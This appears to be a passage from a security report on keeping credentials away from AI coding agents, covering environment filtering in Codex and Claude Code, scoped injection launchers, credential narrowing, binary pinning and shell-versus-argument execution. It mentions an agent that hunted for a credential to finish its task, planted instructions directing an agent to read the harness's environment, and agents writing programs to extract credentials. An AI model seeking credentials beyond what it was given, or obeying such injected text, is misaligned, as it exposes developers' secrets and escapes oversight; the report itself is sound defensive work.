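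This report classes the features that Microsoft calls defence in depth as hardening measures. A designer can ask, as Microsoft does, whether the vendor would treat a bypass of a control as a defect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Linux Kernel Flaw Leaks SSH Keys and Password Hashes* describes a recent defect, an error that the security company Qualys found in the Linux kernel's process-access check. While a privileged process was giving up its rights, an ordinary user could briefly reach it and obtain SSH private keys and the system's password hashes. The error had been in Linux since November 2016 and affected default installations of Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu. The kernel developers and distributions patched it, but they have no such patch for a test script that reads the harness's environment, because the documented rules allow that access.

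The flaw also shows that a security boundary can fail, as this one did for more than nine years. A designer who relies on a boundary still has to install updates.

A control is a boundary for a credential only if it covers every route to that credential. The kernel enforces Yama's restriction, and a test process can't switch it off, but that isn't enough, because the process may still find the same credential in an `environ` file or a configuration file. Separate accounts and sandboxes can cover every route if the designer also keeps the credential out of the files and sockets they share.

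### What same-user protection is still good for

Protection within one account can't keep a credential from an attacker who can run any code and is prepared to search for it, but it can still help, because many credentials leak to something less capable or less determined. Some developers go further and conclude that such protection is pointless. *(The Futility of) Keeping Secrets from Yourself* takes roughly this view, and warns that a design is doomed if it relies on a program to keep a secret from a local attacker.

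Withholding a credential from a program helps most clearly against accidental reads, because the program can't accidentally print a credential it never received. For example, the coding assistant that NordLayer describes printed its own environment and didn't inspect other processes.

A same-user control can also work against a hostile instruction if the agent has only a few narrow tools. For example, if the harness lets the model read project files and look up documentation but not run commands, a planted instruction might tell the model to read the harness's `environ` file, but the file tool will reject the request because the path is outside the project. This protection fails if the model can also edit a test and run the test suite, because it can then put any code in the test, and that code can access anything the account can.

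Some malicious code, such as the altered Codecov script, looks only at its own environment. A build pipeline with no credentials in its environment would not have lost any this way. Keeping credentials out of the environment is becoming less effective, because recent malware such as Mini Shai-Hulud also searches files.

Polencic's agent looked for a credential in order to finish its task, not out of hostility or mere carelessness. Filtering its environment would not have hidden a credential that the tool kept elsewhere in the account. Agents will probably search for credentials more often as they get better at working around obstacles.

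How well a same-user control works therefore depends on what the attacker or the agent tries. Suppose a developer filters the test suite's environment but starts the harness from a shell with five exported credentials. A test that prints its variables would not leak the credentials, and a script like Codecov's would not find them, but the `agent-framework` malware could still take all five from the harness.

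## How can a credential be given only to the command that needs it?

Of the five credentials in the earlier example, `terraform plan` needs only the cloud key, and the test suite needs none. A developer can come close to giving each command only the credentials it needs by combining three steps. Filtering keeps credentials out of the environments of ordinary commands. Scoped injection then gives a named credential to the one command that needs it. Narrowing limits what the credential permits and how long it lasts, which reduces the harm someone can do after stealing it.

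### Filtering the environment by name

A harness can build a child process's environment in two ways. With an allowlist, it starts from an empty environment and adds only the variables on the list. With a denylist, it copies everything and then removes the variables whose names suggest they hold secrets.

OpenAI's Codex has a denylist that removes any variable with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in its name. The code in *exec env.rs*, a source file from a variant of Codex, compares these words with the variable's name and never examines its value. Suppose the developer's five credentials have these names, all of them common:

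| Variable | What it holds | Does the filter remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` | The cloud key | Yes |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | A GitHub access token | Yes |
| `OPENAI_API_KEY` | A key for a model provider | Yes |
| `DATABASE_URL` | A database address that includes a user name and password | No |
| `PGPASSWORD` | A password for the database system PostgreSQL | No |

The last two would still reach all 33 processes, so 66 of the 165 copies would remain. Terraform would lose the cloud key and fail. The filter would also remove harmless variables such as `MAX_TOKENS`, a common name for the limit on a model's answer length.

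A developer can add more patterns. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026) suggests 13 for Codex, including `PGPASSWORD` and `DATABASE_URL`. These patterns would catch both credentials that got through, but would miss a GitHub token in a variable called `GH_PAT`.

An allowlist takes more work to set up than a denylist, but the main reason to prefer it is that omissions are easier to notice. If a variable is missing from the allowlist, the command that needs it usually breaks and the developer adds it. When someone forgets a pattern on a denylist, every command still works, so nobody notices that a credential has reached commands that don't need it.

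Bernstein, a tool that starts coding agents from several vendors, uses an allowlist. It passes each agent only a basic set of environment variables and the few that agent needs, such as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` for Claude Code. This excludes `DATABASE_URL` without anyone having to recognise it as a secret. The agent still receives its own model key, and whether its child processes get that key depends on the agent.

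Either kind of filter can cause confusing failures. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* describes tools that reported a failed login after Codex removed their token, with nothing to suggest that Codex was the cause. A harness could prevent much of this confusion by listing the names of the variables it removed, without their values.

### What Codex and Claude Code remove

OpenAI has changed at least once which environment variables Codex passes to commands by default. Before May 2025, everything that Codex's shell tools ran received the user's `OPENAI_API_KEY`, so OpenAI added the `shell_environment_policy` setting. By default, the first version of this setting passed on only a small core of variables, such as `HOME` and `PATH`, and turned on the name filter.

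OpenAI later made full inheritance the default, saying that the core set had been "too clever" and that users could control the environment when they start Codex. Users who do this get better protection than the setting offers, because the credentials never enter Codex's own starting environment. But few are likely to do it unless something prompts them.

OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* described the name filter as on by default in May 2026, but the Chinese edition, *示例配置*, described it as off by default in September 2026. OpenAI may have changed the program or only corrected the description. If the September version is right, Codex passes on all 165 copies in the example unless the developer changes the settings.

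The September version describes these settings:

| Setting | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `inherit` | Chooses the starting set: `all`, `core` or `none` | `all` |
| `ignore_default_excludes` | When true, skips the KEY, SECRET and TOKEN filter | `true` |
| `filters` | Lists name patterns to remove, or the only ones to keep | No patterns |
| `set` | Adds variables with fixed values | No variables |
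| `allow_login_shell` | Lets a command run in a login shell, which reads the user's profile scripts | `true` |

To turn on the name filter, a developer has to set `ignore_default_excludes` to `false`, a double negative that is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* recommends starting from `none` or `core` and adding what the task needs.

The order of the rules also matters, because Codex applies the removal patterns, then adds the variables in `set`, and finally drops any variable that isn't on the list of names to keep. An example in *Advanced Configuration* sets `PATH` and `MY_FLAG` but keeps only `PATH` and `HOME`, so the child receives only `PATH`. The May documentation said that values in `set` always take precedence, so a developer who relied on it would expect the child to receive `MY_FLAG` too.

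A list of names to keep cannot add anything either. Vaughan proposes passing a token for the error tracker Sentry by starting from `core` and listing the token's name, but `core` doesn't contain the token, so there is nothing to keep. Putting the token in `set` would work, but OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* explains that values in `set` go to every child process, so the test suite would get the token too. The token would also be stored in a plaintext configuration file.

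A login shell can undo the filtering because it reads the user's profile scripts. If those scripts export the credentials that Codex removed, the command receives them again. Setting `allow_login_shell` to `false` prevents this.

Codex may also write the credentials to disk before filtering them. To speed up repeated commands, it saves a snapshot of the developer's shell settings at the start of a session, and OpenAI lists this feature as on by default. Vaughan, summarising two user reports from July 2026, writes that the snapshot includes every exported variable in plaintext except `PWD` and `OLDPWD`, which hold directory names. The filter on child processes doesn't cover this file, and any process running as the same user can read it. OpenAI may have fixed this since, so developers can check the `shell_snapshots` folder to see whether their installation is affected.

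Creating the snapshot also runs the shell's start-up script. If that script fetches a password from a password manager, a fingerprint prompt can appear when the developer has only opened Codex. A developer who approves the prompt releases a credential that no task needed.

The evidence on Claude Code is weaker because it comes from *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial, undated copy of the program's source that may not match current versions. According to a comment in the code, when Claude Code runs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated pipelines, it removes certain credentials from the environments of shells, hooks and local tool servers. This is meant to stop a prompt injection from using a command to leak them. Claude Code keeps its own copies because it needs them to contact the model.

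Removing variables by exact name avoids mistakes such as deleting `MAX_TOKENS`, but a fixed list can't include names that a team invents. Processes running as the same user may still be able to read the copies that Claude Code keeps.

Developers can also expose a credential more widely by putting it in a settings file. Anthropic explains that a variable in a settings file applies every time Claude Code runs, while one set in the shell lasts only for that terminal session. A credential that only one task needs should therefore stay out of the settings file.

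### Starting the agent itself with a clean environment

The filters in Codex and Claude Code act between the harness and its child processes. A wrapper can act earlier, when the harness itself starts. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes one for projects whose agents handle security reports that are not yet public. The developer loads a script, `agent-iso.sh`, from the shell's start-up file and starts Claude Code with `claude-iso`. The wrapper gives the agent a clean environment, so a test process that reads the harness's starting environment won't find the credentials exported in the shell.

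The wrapper doesn't protect credential files, so Apache Magpie also runs the agent's commands in a sandbox that blocks most of the home directory. One exception is `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, which runs outside the sandbox because it needs the login stored on the machine. Magpie blocks the `gh` command that prints the token and requires approval for commands that change something. According to the project, this setup does not eliminate the risk of stolen credentials but "reduces it to the project tree".

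### Injecting a credential through a reference

`terraform plan` still needs its cloud key after filtering. With reference-based injection, the model writes only the name of a stored credential, and a launcher looks up the value and gives it to the child process. The key therefore doesn't need to be in the model's context.

AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes a launcher called `asm-exec`, which works with AWS Secrets Manager, a service that stores credentials. A database query would run as follows:

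1. The model writes a command for the database client `psql`, with `{{resolve:secretsmanager:prod/db-creds:SecretString:password}}` in place of the password. This names the stored secret and the field to take from it.
2. The harness starts `asm-exec` and passes it the command.
3. `asm-exec` requests the value from a credential service on the same machine. If that service isn't available, it sends AWS a request signed with the developer's AWS credentials.
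4. It replaces the reference with the password and starts `psql`.
5. `psql` logs in to the database, and the harness returns the query's results to the model.

The transcript contains the reference and the results. The password exists in the memory of `asm-exec` and in the arguments of `psql`.

AWS supplies a hook with the launcher. Before the harness runs a tool call, the hook checks whether the call requests a secret directly from Secrets Manager. If so, the hook blocks it and tells the agent to use a reference instead. But such a hook checks only the call itself, so it can miss a request that a running test script makes.

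AWS accurately calls the arrangement "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary". A process that runs as the same user and can use the developer's AWS credentials can request the secret without `asm-exec`. The model also chooses which program receives the secret, and AWS describes no restriction on that choice. If the program prints its arguments, the secret enters the model's context. AWS advises customers to limit which secrets the developer's credentials can read and to monitor requests.

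The password manager 1Password has a similar command, `op run`, which takes its references from environment variables. A developer can write a file that sets `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` to an address beginning with `op://`, which identifies an item in the password vault. When the developer or the agent runs `terraform plan` through `op run`, the launcher fetches the item and starts Terraform with the real value in its environment. By default, it masks that value in Terraform's output. Some launchers, such as Agent Secret, prompt a person for approval before releasing the credential.

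The file contains no secret, so the developer can keep it with the project. It should list only what Terraform needs, because `op run` resolves every reference it finds. If the developer replaced all five exported credentials with references in the shell's start-up script, the test suite would inherit only the harmless references, but `op run` would give Terraform all five real values. Terraform's two plugins would inherit them too, making 15 copies in total. A separate file for each command avoids this.

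### Which route should the value take to the child?

`asm-exec` puts the credential in the child process's arguments, and `op run` puts it in the child's environment. A launcher can also write it to a file or send it through a pipe, a temporary channel between two processes. The child can read from the pipe through standard input, where programs normally read typed text, or through another file descriptor, a number that a process uses to refer to an open file or pipe.

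The table describes an ordinary Linux system where all programs run under the developer's account. An administrator can read the value in every case.

| Route | Who else can read it? | For how long? | Do the child's descendants get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Usually any same-user process | Until the child exits | Yes, by default |
| Command argument | Usually any account on the machine | Until the child exits, and longer if the system logs commands | Not automatically, but they can read the child's arguments |
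| File that only its owner can read | Any same-user process | Until someone deletes it, and longer in backups | Not automatically, but they can open the file |
| Pipe to standard input | A same-user process that opens the pipe in time | Until the child reads it | They may inherit the pipe, but not what the child has already read |
| Pipe to another file descriptor | A same-user process that opens the pipe in time | Until the child reads it | The same, unless the child closes the pipe first |

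Command-line arguments are the worst choice on a shared machine because other users can usually list them. On a laptop with one user, they are not much worse than environment variables. AWS also shows how to use `asm-exec` to pass a password to a Docker container as an environment variable, which puts the password in the arguments of the `docker` command as well as in the container's environment.

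Passing the credential through a pipe leaves the fewest traces. The value exists only in memory once the child has read it, and Linux's default Yama setting prevents most other processes from reading that memory. The child can still pass the value on, for example by putting it in the environment of its own child processes.

The launcher's developer often can't use the best method of passing a credential, because the child process has to support it. Some programs accept a password on standard input, but many cloud tools, including Terraform's plugins, look for credentials in environment variables and files. For these tools, an environment variable set only for the command that needs it is a reasonable compromise.

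Codex can read one of its own credentials through a pipe. A user with a custom model provider can name a helper program that prints the access token to its standard output. OpenAI explains that Codex reads the token from that output and, by default, fetches a new one every five minutes. The token therefore doesn't have to be in Codex's starting environment. But any process running as the same user that can run the helper can also request a token.

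### From 165 copies to 3

Now suppose the developer removes the five credentials from the shell's start-up script, starts the agent from a new terminal, and uses a launcher to give the cloud key to `terraform plan`. Terraform and its two plugins each receive a copy:

1 credential × 3 processes = 3 copies.

There are now 162 fewer copies of the credentials. Removing four credentials from all 33 processes eliminates 132 copies, and removing the cloud key from the 30 test processes eliminates the other 30.

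One or two of the remaining three copies may also be unnecessary. If one plugin manages the cloud account and the other manages GitHub, only the first needs the cloud key. But Terraform starts both plugins, and the launcher can't control what Terraform passes to them.

The 3 copies exist only while Terraform runs, but a background process left over from the test suite may be able to read them during that time. That process might also run the launcher itself, or read the login the launcher uses to fetch the key. Scoped injection greatly reduces the number of processes that receive a credential, but it may not reduce the number that can request one. Under a shared account, it is therefore only a hardening measure, but it is very useful against accidents and simple malware.

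### What the command can still do with the credential

Once Terraform has the key, the launcher can't control what Terraform does with it. It may print the key in a debugging message or save it in a file. Chen and colleagues found that careless printing is common in agent skills, and injection doesn't prevent a program from printing a value it needs.

The program may also misuse the credential. A malicious Terraform plugin would receive the cloud key just as any other plugin would. Even with a legitimate copy of Terraform, the project's configuration files can make it run other programs during `terraform plan`, so an agent that can edit those files can influence which programs inherit the key. A credential proxy avoids this exposure by adding the credential to outgoing requests, so the child process never holds it. The child can still send harmful requests through the proxy.

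Some tools try to redact credentials from output. Dotenvx, a tool for managing environment variables, can run Claude Code with real credentials and replace matching values in its output (Dotenvx, *Redact environment variable secrets in Claude Code*). This reduces accidental display, but the agent and its child processes can still use the credentials or send them over the network.

Redaction by matching also misses a value that a program has changed. For example, the password `blue-kettle-42` becomes `Ymx1ZS1rZXR0bGUtNDI=` in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters. A filter that searches for the original password won't recognise the encoded version, although anyone can convert it back.

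A filter that removes known passwords from a program's output can miss one even when no attacker is involved. Many web services accept a user name and password joined by a colon and encoded in Base64, and a program that logs its requests may print the encoded text. Adding the encoded password to the filter may not help, because Base64 encodes three bytes at a time and the same password can look different after a user name of a different length. A filter could decode everything that resembles Base64, but it could still miss a value that the program had split, compressed or encrypted.

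### Narrowing the credential itself

Narrowing a credential limits what anyone, including a thief, can do with it, whereas filtering and injection try to limit who receives it. The cloud service enforces these limits on its own machines, where an attacker on the developer's laptop can't change them. This makes narrowing a security boundary, unlike filtering or injection under a shared account, but it protects only the resources that the credential can't reach.

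A developer can narrow a credential by permission, by resource and by lifetime. `terraform plan` mainly reads the state of the infrastructure, so it can often use a key that can't create or delete anything. `terraform apply`, which makes the changes, can have a separate key. Both keys can cover a single test project instead of the whole company account. The cloud service can also make them expire after a short time, such as 15 minutes, instead of leaving them valid until someone revokes them.

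Read-only access can still be dangerous. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, which may contain passwords in plaintext, and a key that grants read access to the file exposes them. The developer has to consider how sensitive the data is as well as what the key can change.

A short lifetime helps most when a thief doesn't use a stolen credential immediately. Many of the secrets stolen through the malicious Nx packages still worked when GitGuardian checked them. Credentials that expired after 15 minutes would probably have been useless by then. Expiry also helps with copies in old transcripts, logs and backups, which a developer may never find.

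A short credential lifetime helps much less against an attack that is already running. The source code attributed to Claude Code leaves GitHub's token in the environments of child processes because scripts need it. According to a comment in the code, the token covers one job and expires when the workflow ends. This is a sensible compromise, but a job may last long enough for an attacker to act, as the TanStack incident showed.

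A service can also make a credential available only during the part of a job that needs it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the cloud version of Codex makes secrets available during environment set-up and removes them before the agent starts work. The set-up script can therefore use a token to download private packages without the agent inheriting it. Kiro, by contrast, exposes secrets to the sandbox while the task runs. Codex's approach doesn't suit tasks in which the agent itself needs the credential, and if the set-up script saves the token in a file, the agent may find it there.

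If the developer's laptop holds a permanent key that can request temporary 15-minute keys, a thief will prefer to steal the permanent one. A thief who steals a temporary key with permission to create other keys can also replace it before it expires. The developer therefore has to deny the temporary key that permission and keep the means of requesting new keys away from the agent's processes.

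## What does checking the program before starting it achieve?

The launcher gives the cloud key to `terraform plan`, but it first has to find the file that the name `terraform` refers to, and that file may not be the one that HashiCorp, Terraform's maker, published. Binary pinning addresses this by checking the program against a path, hash or signature recorded in advance. The launcher starts the program, or releases a credential to it, only if the program matches the record.

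### How a name becomes a program

A shell looks for a command in each directory listed in `PATH`, from left to right, and starts the first executable file with the right name. Most libraries that start programs do the same. Suppose a developer has this `PATH`:

`/home/dev/.local/bin:/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin`

The real Terraform is in `/usr/local/bin`. The developer owns the first directory, so an agent running under the developer's account can write to it. If a file named `terraform` appears there, the launcher will start that file and give it the cloud key. On Windows, a search for a bare program name usually checks the current directory, which may be the project itself, before the directories in `PATH`.

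This can happen without an attacker. An agent that finds that a project needs an older version of Terraform may download it into `.local/bin`, and every later `terraform` command will use that copy. A malicious package could put its own program in the same place. In the Datadog test described earlier, a project's settings changed the search list, and Claude Code ran a program from the repository instead of Git.

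nvk, in *Agent Security Stack*, objects to trusting whatever dependencies a familiar command happens to find on `PATH`. The page describes Agent Bondage, an experimental launcher that starts coding agents only from recorded files. kovra's *Threat model* describes a related rule in another tool, which injects its most sensitive credentials only into reviewed programs on an allowlist. Without this rule, an agent could write a program, request a credential for it and have the program return the value.

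### Pinning by path, hash or signature

| Pin | What it detects | What it misses | Work at an upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute path | A program with the same name in another directory | A changed file at the same path | None, if the path stays the same |
| Content hash | Any change to the file | A file that was already malicious when someone recorded the hash | Someone has to approve the new file and record its hash |
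| Publisher's signature | An altered file, or one from another publisher | A malicious or outdated release with a valid signature | Usually none |

A path pin is effective only if the permissions on the file and on every directory above it prevent the file from being replaced. On most Linux systems, the administrator owns `/usr/bin`, so a same-user process can't replace a program there. On Apple Silicon Macs, the package manager Homebrew installs programs under `/opt/homebrew`, which the user normally owns, so a same-user process can replace a program there without changing its path.

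Agent Secret, the approval-based launcher, has to deal with both kinds of directory. It fetches credentials through a helper program from the password manager Bitwarden, so a fake helper could steal them before any approved command started. According to kovyrin's *Agent Secret*, the launcher doesn't search `PATH` for this helper. The helper must be at a fixed common path, and either be in a stable location that the system owns or have Bitwarden's signature. One of the supported paths is under `/opt/homebrew`, where the path alone would be weak evidence that the helper is genuine.

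A content hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, changing even one byte gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Someone therefore has to approve a new hash after every upgrade. A team that pins 12 tools and upgrades each one monthly has to approve 144 hashes a year. The team will be tempted to let a script record them, but then whatever the upgrade installed will pass the check.

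Agent Bondage's documentation treats every upgrade as a security event that needs deliberate approval. That approval is more reliable if the person compares the new hash with a list the publisher has signed, as HashiCorp's users can. Even then, a hash shows only that the file matches the record. Checking litellm against a hash recorded before the March 2026 attack would have flagged the malicious release as changed, but a hash recorded during the 40-minute attack would have matched the malware.

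Signature pins keep working after upgrades because the publisher signs each new version with the same identity. They work best on macOS and Windows, which can check a program's signature when it starts. Linux distributions usually check signatures when they install a package, and ordinary Linux programs don't carry a signature that the launcher could check later. A signature pin should name the program as well as the publisher. Apple signs the shells that come with macOS, so a pin that accepts anything signed by Apple would accept a shell, which can run any command.

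For most tools, the best starting point is to check that the program's path is in a directory that only the administrator can change, and to check its signature where the system supports that. Checking a hash is worth the extra work for a tool that rarely changes and receives a powerful credential.

### The file checked must be the file executed

A launcher that hashes `/usr/local/bin/terraform` and then starts `/usr/local/bin/terraform` looks up the path twice. If another process replaces the file in between, the launcher starts a program it never checked. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The Unix program sudo, which runs permitted commands with another account's rights, has had this problem more than once. A Sudo advisory describes a race in how older versions validated a command's path, which could let a user with limited sudo rights run any command.

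sudo 1.8.7 introduced hash pins for commands. The manual suggested them for cases where the user could write to the command's file or its directory. However, Milburn (2015), in *race condition checking digests/checksums in sudoers*, pointed out that sudo checked the hash while matching its rules and executed the program later, in an independent step. MITRE (2015), which assigns identifiers to publicly known flaws, noted that sudo matched the rules before prompting for a password. A user could therefore leave the prompt open while replacing the file.

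sudo's maintainer, Todd Miller, already knew of the race. In a 2013 message quoted by Racky (2013), in *Sudo with PEP (Privilege Extension Prevention)*, he wrote that a hash can stop a modified program from running but that a writable directory leaves this gap. The Linux distribution CentOS (2016) later revised the manual's advice to warn about it. Miller (2017), in *sudo changeset 10817:6a7623aa9a64*, added a setting that controls whether sudo executes a command by its path or through an open file.

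Launchers for agents can easily repeat this mistake. If one checks Terraform's hash and then waits for a person to approve the command, the gap lasts as long as the person takes to answer. The launcher should do the check after the approval, and in a way that doesn't look up the path again:

1. Open the program file once, which gives the launcher a file descriptor.
2. Read the contents through that descriptor and compute the hash.
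3. Compare the hash with the recorded one.
4. Start the program with `fexecve`, which takes the descriptor instead of a path.

A launcher can open a program file, hash its contents through the file descriptor, and then run the program from that descriptor with `fexecve`. If someone puts another file at the path after the launcher opens the original, the descriptor still refers to the original. Linux man-pages' *fexecve(3)* gives this kind of check as the reason the function exists. It also warns that `fexecve` doesn't help if someone changes the original file's contents after the launcher hashes them, so the file's permissions have to prevent changes.

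Making the program file read-only protects it only if the file belongs to another account, such as the administrator's. If the developer owns the file, a process under the developer's account can make it writable again. On Linux, the launcher can instead copy the program into a file in memory, seal the copy so that nobody can change it, and then hash and execute the copy. This can break programs that look for other files next to their own.

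### Checking the process that requests a credential

A broker can also check a program after it has started, when it requests a credential. SHADI, an open-source runtime for agents from the AGNTCY project, combines this with rules that name an exact executable. A rule can put a credential in that program's environment, but AGNTCY's *Architecture* classes this as disclosure and prefers to deliver the credential through a broker. On Linux and macOS, an agent can start a tool that receives a credential the agent itself never holds:

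1. SHADI starts the agent and gives it the broker's address and a nonce, a value that is valid only for this launch.
2. The agent starts the tool.
3. The tool connects to the broker and requests the credential.
4. The broker checks the process, its executable path and, if the rule includes one, its SHA-256 hash.
5. The broker sends the credential once and closes the channel.

SHADI keeps the credential out of the tool's starting environment, where other processes run by the same user could usually read it. But the tool has to be able to request the credential. An unmodified Terraform plugin can't, so it would need an adapter. If the adapter put the credential in an environment variable, those other processes could usually read it again.

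The hash in step 4 is optional, and without it the broker accepts whatever file is at the permitted path. For Windows, which uses a different delivery method where the launched program inherits a handle (a reference to an open system resource), AGNTCY's *Security Notes* describes an optional hash setting "to avoid path-only trust". The check-to-use gap can also occur in reverse, if someone replaces the file after the process has started and the broker then hashes the replacement. On Linux, the broker can avoid this by reading `/proc/PID/exe`, which refers to the file the process is actually running.

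*Delegated authority, running locally* (Culea, 2026) explains that 1Password for Claude verifies the connecting application's code signature before the agent gets anything, and that a person then approves each request. The article also proposes a broader design in which 1Password would check the signature at every request and issue an identity token lasting ten minutes or less. Culea presents most of that design as a goal, not a finished product.

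Checking the program before starting it prevents an unsigned script from claiming to be Claude. The check doesn't show why Claude made the request, and text in a web page may have prompted it. Culea acknowledges that a signature is a strong signal but not hardware-backed proof, and that another process running as the same user may still be able to copy a token from memory while it is valid.

### Interpreters, package trees and variables that load code

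Many command-line tools are scripts. When a developer runs `npm`, the package installer that comes with Node.js, the system starts Node.js, which then reads npm's JavaScript files. A launcher that pins only the Node.js program doesn't check those files, and Node.js will run any JavaScript file it receives. The same is true of Python and its scripts.

The launcher therefore has to check the interpreter, the main script and the script's package tree, which is the set of files it loads. Agent Bondage verifies the target, the interpreter and the package tree before it starts an agent. One way to record a package tree is to hash every file and then hash the resulting list, so that a change to any file changes the final value.

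The check-to-use gap is harder to close for a package tree, which can contain thousands of files. The launcher can hold one program file open, but an interpreter finds each module by path and may load it several minutes after starting. `fexecve` also works less well with scripts. The launcher normally sets its descriptor to close when the new program starts, but a script's interpreter needs that descriptor to read the script, so the call fails. If the launcher leaves the descriptor open, the script inherits it. Installing the whole tree in a directory that the agent can't write to is simpler and also covers modules that load late.

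Recent versions of Linux let an interpreter check whether the kernel would allow a script to be executed before running it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes the flag for this and the settings that tell interpreters to enforce the result. The interpreter has to support the feature, and the kernel needs a policy that separates trustworthy scripts from others. Ordinary file permissions aren't enough under a shared account, because an agent that writes a script can also mark it executable.

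Environment variables can make even a correctly pinned program load other code. These are some common ones:

| Variable | Where it applies | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| `LD_PRELOAD` | Most programs on Linux that use shared libraries | Load an extra library at start-up |
| `DYLD_INSERT_LIBRARIES` | Programs on macOS without the hardened runtime | Load an extra library at start-up |
| `NODE_OPTIONS` | Node.js | Add options, including one that loads a module |
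| `PYTHONPATH` | Python | Add directories to search for modules |
| `BASH_ENV` | The Bash shell, when it runs a script | Name a file to run first |
| `TF_CLI_CONFIG_FILE` | Terraform | Name a settings file, which can change where Terraform finds its plugins |

A launcher that copies the agent's environment and adds the cloud key also passes on these variables. Building the environment from an allowlist is safer, and it should include a fixed `PATH` because Terraform and its plugins may look up other programs by name. Even an empty environment doesn't protect against changes to settings files in the home directory. Terraform, for example, reads one there by default, and a process running as the same user can edit it.

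### A pinned program still follows the project's files

Even if the launcher confirms that Terraform is in a protected directory and that its hash and publisher match the record, and gives it an environment containing only the cloud key and a few harmless variables, an agent that can edit the project's configuration can still get the key to another program.

Terraform's documented external data source feature runs a program named in the project's configuration and reads the program's output as data. HashiCorp intends it for exceptional cases, such as fetching a value from a system that has no suitable plugin. Terraform normally reads data sources during `terraform plan`, so the program can run before anyone has agreed to change the infrastructure.

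In the running example, Terraform and its two plugins held three copies of the cloud key. The external data source needs its own plugin, which then starts the named program. If each process passes on its environment, the number of copies becomes:

1 credential × (3 + 2) processes = 5 copies.

The fifth copy is in a program the agent may have written a minute earlier. Terraform passed every check because it did what its documentation describes. This works only if the project has the plugin for external data sources, but an agent that can run `terraform init`, which installs plugins, can usually add it.

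Terraform also pins its plugins. A lock file in the project records their hashes, and `terraform init` checks downloaded plugins against them. This helps if someone replaces a plugin on the download server. It doesn't stop an agent that can edit the project, because the agent can change the lock file. The lock file also doesn't cover a script that an external data source runs, because the script isn't a plugin.

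Other developer tools work the same way as Terraform. `make` runs the commands in a project's Makefile, npm runs scripts from a package file, and Git can run hooks. Developers use these tools because a project can configure what they do. Command-line arguments can also change what a pinned program does, so the launcher has to control those too. kovra's rule fails in the same way if a reviewed program runs unreviewed code, and kovyrin says that Agent Secret does not protect against malicious approved programs.

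Checking a program's identity establishes which program will receive the key, but not what it will do with it. For `terraform plan`, the developer can require review of changes to the project's configuration before the launcher releases the key, and run the command on a copy of the reviewed files that the agent can't edit. If the agent needs a plan for work nobody has reviewed, it should have a key that can read only a test project. Pinning is still useful in both cases, because reviewing Terraform's configuration achieves little if a different program called `terraform` receives the key.

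### Chrome's App-Bound Encryption

Google has tried to tie credentials to a program's identity on a much larger scale. Chrome stores cookies, small pieces of data that websites use to recognise a browser. Someone who copies a login cookie can often use the account without its password. On Windows, Chrome used to encrypt stored cookies with the system's per-user encryption, so malware running under the user's account could decrypt them.

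In July 2024, Google introduced App-Bound Encryption in Chrome 127 for Windows, starting with cookies. A separate service with system privileges helps encrypt the data and records which application the data belongs to. When a program later requests decryption, the service checks that it is the same application. In Chrome's published code, this check compares the program's path. This is a path pin, but a fairly strong one, because Chrome is normally installed in a directory that ordinary users can't change.

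Google said that malware would now need system privileges or have to inject code into Chrome, and that antivirus software could more easily notice either one. It didn't claim that the change would make theft impossible.

By September 2024, the developers of several credential-stealing programs were advertising ways around the protection. Elastic Security Labs examined several of these programs that October. Some took decrypted cookies from Chrome's memory, and others used Chrome's debugging features or gained higher privileges. The first two approaches resemble the Terraform problem because the malware could use the real Chrome instead of imitating it.

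In 2025, Google responded to one of these approaches by making Chrome 136 stop accepting remote-debugging options for a user's default profile. The same year, the security company CyberArk reported a flaw in the encryption design that could let a program without administrator rights recover protected cookies. This failure was different because the service leaked information that its check was supposed to protect.

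These reports show that App-Bound Encryption didn't stop determined malware, but they don't measure how many thefts it prevented. It probably stopped older malware that only copied and decrypted the cookie files, at least until that malware was updated. A launcher running under the developer's own account is less protected than Chrome's checking service, because the agent's processes may be able to change the launcher or its list of pins. Chrome's service runs with privileges that the malware initially lacks.

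Google has also tried to make stolen cookies less useful with Device Bound Session Credentials. Chrome keeps a private key on the device, in a security chip where one is available, and regularly proves to the website that it still has the key. A thief who copies only the cookie can use it for a short time at most, but malware that stays on the victim's machine can still act through the browser.

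## Why pass a command as a list of arguments instead of a line of shell text?

Once a launcher has found the right program, it can give a shell one line of text, such as `terraform plan -no-color`, and let the shell work out what to start. It can also start the program directly with an argument array, which is a list of separate strings such as `["terraform", "plan", "-no-color"]`. Both forms have the same effect here, but they can differ when the command contains a character with special meaning to the shell.

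### One file name, two results

Suppose a project contains a file named `notes; date`, and the agent wants to count its lines with the program `wc`. A separate, harmless program called `date` prints the date and time.

| | Shell text | Argument array |
|---|---|---|
| What the harness passes on | `wc -l notes; date` | `["wc", "-l", "notes; date"]` |
| What `wc` receives | `wc`, `-l`, `notes` | `wc`, `-l`, `notes; date` |
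| What `date` receives | `date` | Nothing, because it doesn't start |
| Result | An error about a missing file `notes`, then the date | The number of lines |

A shell treats an unquoted semicolon in a file name as the end of one command and the start of another. Quotation marks around the name would prevent this, but the name can contain quotation marks too, so the harness would have to escape those. If the harness passes a list of arguments instead, the kernel on Linux or macOS copies each string to the new program unchanged.

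Many other characters have a special meaning in shell text. A dollar sign can introduce a variable or a command whose output the shell inserts, `>` sends output to a file, and `*` stands for any matching file names. In an array, they are ordinary characters. Node.js has separate functions for the two forms, `exec` for shell text and `execFile` for arrays. Python's `subprocess` module uses no shell unless the programmer sets `shell=True`.

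In a web application, the programmer usually writes the command and a stranger supplies only a file name, so keeping the two apart solves much of the problem. With an agent, the model often writes the whole command, so if planted text persuades it to run `date`, it can request `["date"]`. The list is still useful because the launcher can check which program will start and every string it will receive. To check shell text equally well, the launcher would have to predict how the shell will interpret it, including the output of commands that haven't run yet.

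### What a shell can do with a credential

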